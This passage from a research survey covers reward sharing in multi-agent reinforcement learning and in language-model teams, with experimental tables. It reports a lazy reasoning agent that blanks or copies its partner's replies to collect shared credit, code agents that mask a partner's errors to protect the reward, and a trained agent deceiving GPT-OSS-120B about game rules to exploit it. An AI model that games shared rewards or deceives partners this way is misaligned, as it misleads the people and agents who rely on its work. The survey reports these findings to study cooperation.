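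They tested five arrangements in the same Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Arrangement | Total reward per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | −4 | Both defect |
| **Compulsory equal sharing** | −2 | Both cooperate |
| **Equal sharing in any round where both choose it** | −4 | Both defect |
| **Trading stakes of 50 per cent** | −2 | Both cooperate |
| **Trading stakes of 10 per cent** | −2 | Both cooperate |

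Trading was enough even though the option to share was not, probably because traded stakes last. If agents decide whether to share in every round, one can defect and refuse to share at the same time. Once they have traded, neither can take back its reward without the other's consent, so the trade works like the binding contract that Willis and colleagues call for. Two defectors also lose nothing at first by exchanging equal stakes, because they earn the same reward.

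Learning was slow, and the agents that traded in halves drifted towards defection at first. Those that traded in tenths ended up keeping about 40 per cent of their own reward. By Willis and colleagues' formula, they could have kept two thirds in this game, so they shared nearly twice as much as they needed to.

In a small Clean Up map with two agents, Kölle and colleagues used a simpler market. Before each episode, both agents named the share of their own reward they wanted to keep, in steps of 20 per cent, and the larger share applied to both. Either agent could therefore prevent sharing by naming 100 per cent. The agents still learned to share, and the one that started by the river cleaned it while the one that started near the apples picked them. They earned very little without sharing, but even with it their total reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues do not know whether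 it would have stayed there.

These markets have no prices, since the agents always exchange equal percentages of their rewards. An equal exchange is fair between two similar agents, but half of a picker's reward is worth far more than half of a cleaner's. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets prices and matches buyers with sellers. They also leave open whether agents can always find a stable division of stakes.

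### When the size of rewards changes

An incentive payment that is large enough now may become too small if rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, published in January 2026, lists worn sensors, shifting demand and the move from simulation to the real world as possible causes of such changes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation earns 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and its victim 0. In an earlier method called MATE, agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 in this game to make cooperation the better choice. If every reward becomes ten times as large, the agents face the same dilemma but need tokens worth at least 10. LIO can adjust its payments, but this takes time, and the LIO paper caps them at 3 in its version of the game, which is too little to offset a gain of 10 from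 defecting.

The remedy is DRIVE, the method from the previous section in which neighbours compare their rewards. Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports its reward of 4, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with the difference, −4. The defector adds this difference to its reward and the cooperator subtracts it, so the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from 4. Two agents that act alike get equal rewards, so they still learn from 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Cooperating is now better than defecting, by 3 to 0 against a cooperator and by 4 to 1 against a defector. If all rewards grow tenfold, the amounts added and subtracted do too.

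The researchers tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, running each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

- They raised them steadily to five times their original size.
- They shrank them to about 2 per cent.
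- They multiplied them by ten and then raised them further in steps.
- They made them swing up and down, at times almost to zero.

DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three changes and recovered quickly from brief dips under the fourth. MATE was robust only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO handled the changes in four-agent Coins but cooperated much less in the other games.

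Stakes should also withstand such changes, because a 40 per cent stake in a reward grows with the reward. The same is true of the fractions that Kong and colleagues' agents give away. The DRIVE experiments did not include a method of this kind.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. A defector that never reports its reward receives no correction and keeps its reward of 4. The paper argues that silence brings no stable advantage because a silent agent also misses favourable corrections, but a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma has none to miss. False replies could also penalise agents that have done nothing wrong.

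### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

DRIVE agents have to tell each other what rewards they received. LIO agents can estimate one another's policies, but they still need to know the others' rewards, which are usually private outside a simulation. An agent also usually cannot add a payment to another agent's learning signal itself, so a payment has an effect only if the recipient's owner lets it count toward that signal. Two papers from October 2026 describe agents that cooperate without seeing or transferring rewards.

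Mohamed and colleagues had agents estimate each other's rewards, which an agent can add to its learning signal or use only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. The table compares two of their methods in Clean Up with five agents, with results averaged over eight runs. The last row is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which is low if any agent gets very little.

| | True rewards, agents value others' gains | Estimated rewards, agents dislike inequality |
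|---|---|---|
| **Collective return** | 1,530 | About 1,350 |
| **Cleaning** | Two agents did 96% | Each did about a fifth |
| **Poorest agent's return** | 0 | Close to the average |
| **Geometric mean** | 70 | 270 |

Agents that disliked inequality did worse when they saw other agents' true rewards than when they estimated them, probably because the agents that made estimates also looked ahead. To an agent that judges only by past rewards, one that has just eaten an apple seems much better off than one that has been cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Agents that saw the true rewards and strongly disliked being ahead stopped eating altogether.

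When each agent could see only the 15-by-15 area around itself, predictions about the future misled the agents that disliked inequality, and their cooperation collapsed. Agents that used the estimates only to decide how strongly to reinforce actions continued to cooperate. In Commons Harvest with a full view, these agents earned twice the collective return of selfish agents and ate their apples four times later on average.

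Fairness could also reduce returns. In Escape Room, the agents that shared the lever-pulling earned only about a quarter of the best possible return, because they had no way to tell whose turn it was.

To test agents that value apples differently, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 to two of the five Clean Up agents and 1 to the other three. The reward estimates were then wrong, but the collective return was still similar to the return with true rewards, and the poorest agent was still better off. None of the methods, with true or estimated rewards, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

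*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* describes agents that use their own value estimates to judge outcomes for both players. An agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action, then swaps the two roles and estimates what the result would be worth to it in the partner's place. Adding this value to its own gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one.

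In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose the agent expects its partner to defect. If it cooperates, it earns 0 but would have earned 4 in its partner's place, for a total of 4. If it defects, it earns 1 and would have earned 1 in its partner's place, for a total of 2. It therefore cooperates even with a defector, as it would under a team reward, so a selfish partner can exploit it.

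To prevent this, the agent compares its partner's actions with those its own cooperative policy would have chosen, and keeps a running total of how much worse off the partner's actions leave it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. The researchers paired this agent with an ordinary PPO learner in three repeated games. One was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If the numbers match, both players get the number they named.

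| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two PPO learners, total** | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| **Always cooperative agent** | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| **Its PPO partner** | 3.7 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| **Switching agent and PPO learner, total** | 5.99 | 7.98 | 16.8 |
| **Best possible total** | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Switching let the agent bring its partner close to full cooperation in the first two games, although both agents were still learning and neither saw the other's reward. The method also worked between two such agents whose rewards differed in size, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order.

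Retaliation was less useful in a small two-agent version of Clean Up. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14, a PPO learner and a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO learner and an always cooperative agent earned 18. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent made its partner clean more, but it also tried far more often to zap its partner out of play, where the partner could not clean.

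The method is so far limited to two players, where an agent knows who defected. In a larger group, it would also need a way to punish the defector without harming those that cooperated.

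## Language-model agents trained on a common reward

Since 2025, researchers have also trained teams of language models with reinforcement learning, usually with one score for the whole team. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits such teams into the standard model. An agent's observation is its prompt, and its action is the whole response it writes. Every agent writes one response per turn, and an episode ends when the team finishes the task or reaches a turn limit. Each agent's instructions give it a role, such as planning or checking.

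Most of these methods build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which a model generates several responses to the same task. A response's advantage is its score minus the average score of those responses. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Liu and colleagues' version, MAGRPO, scores the agents' joint result and gives every agent the same advantage.

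Suppose two agents write a program together, one writing a helper function and the other the main function. Four attempts score 4, 2, 2 and 0, so their advantages relative to the mean are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Both agents become more likely to write what they wrote in the first attempt. If the helper function in that attempt was wrong and the main function worked around it, the agent that wrote the helper still learns to repeat the mistake.

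### Two writers and two programmers

Liu and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models in these two roles. The reward had four levels: defining both functions, valid syntax, the share of tests passed, and a bonus if the main function properly used the helper. A level counted only if the program met the requirements of the levels before it. The table shows results on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that two agents can sensibly divide.

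| | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| **One 7-billion model, untrained** | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| **One 7-billion model, trained** | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| **Two 3-billion models, prompting only** | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| **Two 3-billion models, trained, one turn** | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| **Two 3-billion models, trained, several turns** | 68.4% | 75.0% |

(The untrained pair in the table worked in parallel. It passed about 55 per cent of the tests when the second agent could read the first one's function.)

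Training helped the pair, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the common reward, because Liu and colleagues didn't train any pair on separate rewards. The pair in the last row also received error reports between turns, but the single models did not.

Without much training data suited to cooperation, the main agent typically did little more than add backup code or small extras to the helper's solution. Backup code makes the program more reliable, but it also keeps the helper's mistakes from lowering the common reward.

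In a second experiment, two smaller Qwen3 models each summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. Their score rose from 23 per cent of the maximum with prompting alone to 95 per cent after training. The score combined the summaries' lengths, their overlap in vocabulary and their use of transition words such as "however", but it did not measure whether the summaries were accurate.

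### Sharing only the later scores

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) used a partly shared reward in their method, MAPoRL. Several models first answer a question separately and then discuss it over several turns. A verifier, which is another model, scores every answer. An agent's signal for a turn combines the score of its own answer with the average score of all agents' answers in later turns:

signal for a turn = score of own answer + average of everyone's later scores

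(This leaves out the weights on later turns.) An early answer can therefore earn reward by helping the others, even if it is wrong. The last turn has no later scores, so each agent learns only from its own score. The agents' interests are closely aligned, but their reward signals differ, which should make credit assignment easier than with one final score.

Park and colleagues trained Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models on school mathematics and on judging whether one statement follows from another. According to the summary in *Avalon-M1*, models that trained together collaborated better than models that trained separately. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reward sharing, because models that trained separately also never practised with their partners.

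*Avalon-M1* gives every agent the same collective advantage, without estimating individual contributions, and lets the agents learn their roles. It notes that few other methods do this. Most either train only the planning agent and leave the workers unchanged, or try to estimate what each agent contributed. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), teams did better when the main agent and its sub-agents trained together than when only the main agent trained.

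### An agent that copies its partner

A common reward can produce lazy agents among language models, as it did among Sunehag and colleagues' agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in ReMA, an earlier system for solving mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a "reasoning" agent is supposed to carry it out. They take turns, and every turn gets the same credit from the final result. After training, the reasoning agent often left its reply blank, or summarised or copied what its partner had written. It still got full credit whenever its partner solved the problem.

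Both agents were the same network with different instructions, and that network had learned to do the work in only one of the two roles. This laziness therefore did not come from a conflict of interest.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model from attending to one agent's step and checked how much its predictions for the next step changed. A small change means the step had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of three problems.

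Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the learning rule, which divides each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. If two conversations both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. The rule therefore reinforces a blank reply that leads to a short, successful conversation more strongly than a useful reply that leads to a longer one.

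Their formula applies the same weights to a negative advantage, so each turn of a short failed conversation gets a larger penalty. This contradicts their claim that short conversations are penalised less when they fail. The rule therefore favours brevity only in conversations that score above average, and it explains laziness less completely than they suggest.

Their method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

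- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It gives each step extra credit for its influence on the next step, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. (The formula as printed subtracts in the wrong order and would favour steps with little influence, presumably because of a misprint.)
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent gets a reward if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

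The next table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Two agents, prompting only** | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| **Two agents, ReMA** | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| **One agent, trained with GRPO** | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| **Two agents, Dr. MAMR** | 58.43 | 62.49 |

A trained pair did worse than a single trained agent with the original common reward, but better with the three changes. On OlympiadBench, one of the larger tests, the smaller model scored 52.3 with all three. The score fell to 50.6 without restarts, 47.9 with the division by turns restored, and 45.3 without the credit for influence.

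An agent can strongly influence its partner without being useful, for example by confidently misleading it, and only the reward for the final result discourages this. A difference reward would avoid the problem by measuring a step's effect on the result itself, but would require finishing each conversation again without that step.

Zhang and colleagues also tried telling ReMA's agents during training not to give trivial replies, but the MATH500 score rose only to 75.6, and the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

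### When doing little is the right choice

An agent that contributes little may simply not be needed. *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language models, uses a team reward that takes this into account. A team gets nothing if no agent finds the right answer. If at least one does, the reward is

team reward = 1 − 0.25 × (fraction of the team's token allowance used)

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If one of four agents solves the problem using its full token allowance while the others write nothing, the team gets 0.94. If all four use their full allowance, it gets 0.75. A successful team therefore earns a higher reward by writing less. The paper does not penalize token use when a team fails, because a failing team could otherwise improve its reward by giving up early.

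The paper also explains why the reward depends on the best answer. Adding up the agents' scores would give larger teams a higher reward just for their size. Averaging the scores would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which encourages the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree.

### Eight answers treated as a team

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies reward sharing to a single model. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct answer the same reward, and the model tends to settle on a few familiar methods. The paper's method, GCPO, treats eight attempts at a problem as a team and redistributes the team's total reward, giving more to correct answers that differ from the rest and nothing to wrong answers.

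A separate program represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers. The value of a set of answers grows with the variety among the correct ones. GCPO then splits the total reward in proportion to each answer's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the set.

For example, suppose three of the eight answers are correct, two of them identical and the third entirely different. With the method's one adjustable constant set to 1, the identical pair is worth log 3 = 1.10 and the different answer log 2 = 0.69. From the total reward of 3, each identical answer then gets 0.92 and the different one gets 1.16.

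The effect is greatest when all eight answers are correct. With ordinary GRPO, the model then learns nothing, because every score equals the average. GCPO still makes the unusual answers more likely and the repeated ones less likely.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Across five mathematics tests, their method averaged 35.3 with the smaller model and 46.9 with the larger, compared with 28.4 and 39.3 for GRPO. The best other method that also encourages variety averaged 32.9 and 44.4.

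The method of sharing the reward seems to have mattered less than what the reward was for. Adding a bonus for variety instead of redistributing a fixed total lowered the single-attempt score only from 49.0 to 48.2, as did replacing the Shapley values with difference rewards. Rewarding variety even in incorrect answers lowered the score to 43.6. The experiment doesn't test whether separate agents would cooperate, because the attempts have no interests of their own.

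### Is a common reward necessary?

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that one training method requires a common reward. Their system, DEAR, manages a debate among language models, which can go wrong when a model with the right answer gives in to a mistaken majority. Wu and colleagues train two small controllers, not the debating models. One controller selects which of the other models' answers each model reads, and the other sets how random each model's next response is. Both controllers get the same reward, for a correct final answer.

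With three copies of Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3 per cent on four mathematics tests. Ordinary debate, which relies only on prompting, scored 65.3 per cent and used three times as many tokens. Taking the most common of 16 separate answers scored 66.6 per cent. These comparisons show that the two controllers were useful, but Wu and colleagues report no test in which the controllers had different rewards.

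Wu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the common reward. They train the controllers with HAPPO, which updates agents one after another and corrects each update for the changes made before it. If the first controller's update raises the probability of a selection from 0.5 to 0.6, HAPPO multiplies the second controller's advantage in debates with that selection by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. They call a shared reward "a necessity" for this step and write that the step would otherwise be ill-defined.

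This claim is too strong. The correction only accounts for the recorded debates coming from the first controller's old policy, and it works with any reward. If the second controller had its own reward for saving tokens and an advantage of −0.5, it would learn from −0.6.

In theory, sufficiently careful updates of this kind never make the team worse when the agents share a common reward, because each update improves the same quantity. When rewards are separate, an update that helps one agent can hurt another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each agent that switches to defecting raises its own reward but lowers the total.

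The argument therefore holds for agents with one goal, which Wu and colleagues state as their premise, but it does not show that agents with different goals should adopt a common reward. Even agents with one goal do not always need identical signals, since difference rewards also encourage each agent to improve the team's result. Wu and colleagues object that the result of a debate cannot be credited to either controller separately. But they assigned credit in a rough way when they removed each controller in turn and found that the one selecting answers mattered most.

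### Language models with different interests

Most joint training of language models assumes a common goal. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that a shared reward removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult, and that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays." It notes that researchers have mostly used mixed-motive games to test language models rather than to train them.

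One exception is *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), in which models contribute to a task one after another, and each weighs the cost of its own contribution against a shared reward. According to the survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the paper proves that a suitably chosen shared reward creates an equilibrium in which every model contributes.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of selfish and shared rewards. In its game Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The agents exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

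The pair earns the most if both agents are honest and the one with the winning hand takes everything. Each agent then averages 50 per round, because they win equally often. If both always ask for all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with the same algorithm, once on each agent's own reward and once on the sum of both agents' rewards. They also tested Advantage Alignment, which adds the partner's advantage, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own. The weight is positive if the agent has done well recently, so it learns to help its partner, and negative if it has done badly, so it learns to retaliate. The table shows average rewards per round over eight training runs.

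| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Summed reward** | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Summed reward** | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Sharing the reward nearly doubled what the pair earned, but it left an agent defenceless against a selfish partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less together but lost little to selfish partners. A new agent trained selfishly against one of them learned to cooperate. Removing only the partner's advantage from the learning rule made agents selfish again.

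Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in selfish play, and the method failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3. Like a shared reward, it also requires information about the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards.

Prompting alone was less reliable. Untrained models instructed to reciprocate did so in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in Trust-and-Split. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning and not trained on the game, was too trusting. A selfish agent trained against it learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

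None of these studies varied the share of reward each agent keeps in steps while holding everything else fixed, as Willis and colleagues did with simpler agents. Piche and colleagues compared only selfish agents with full sharing. Trust-and-Split would suit such an experiment, because far less than full sharing would probably remove the incentive to take coins. An agent with the losing hand gains 1 from each coin it takes, while its partner loses 10. By Willis and colleagues' formula, the agent has no reason to take any if it keeps less than 10/11 of its own reward, so giving away slightly more than 9 per cent should be enough.
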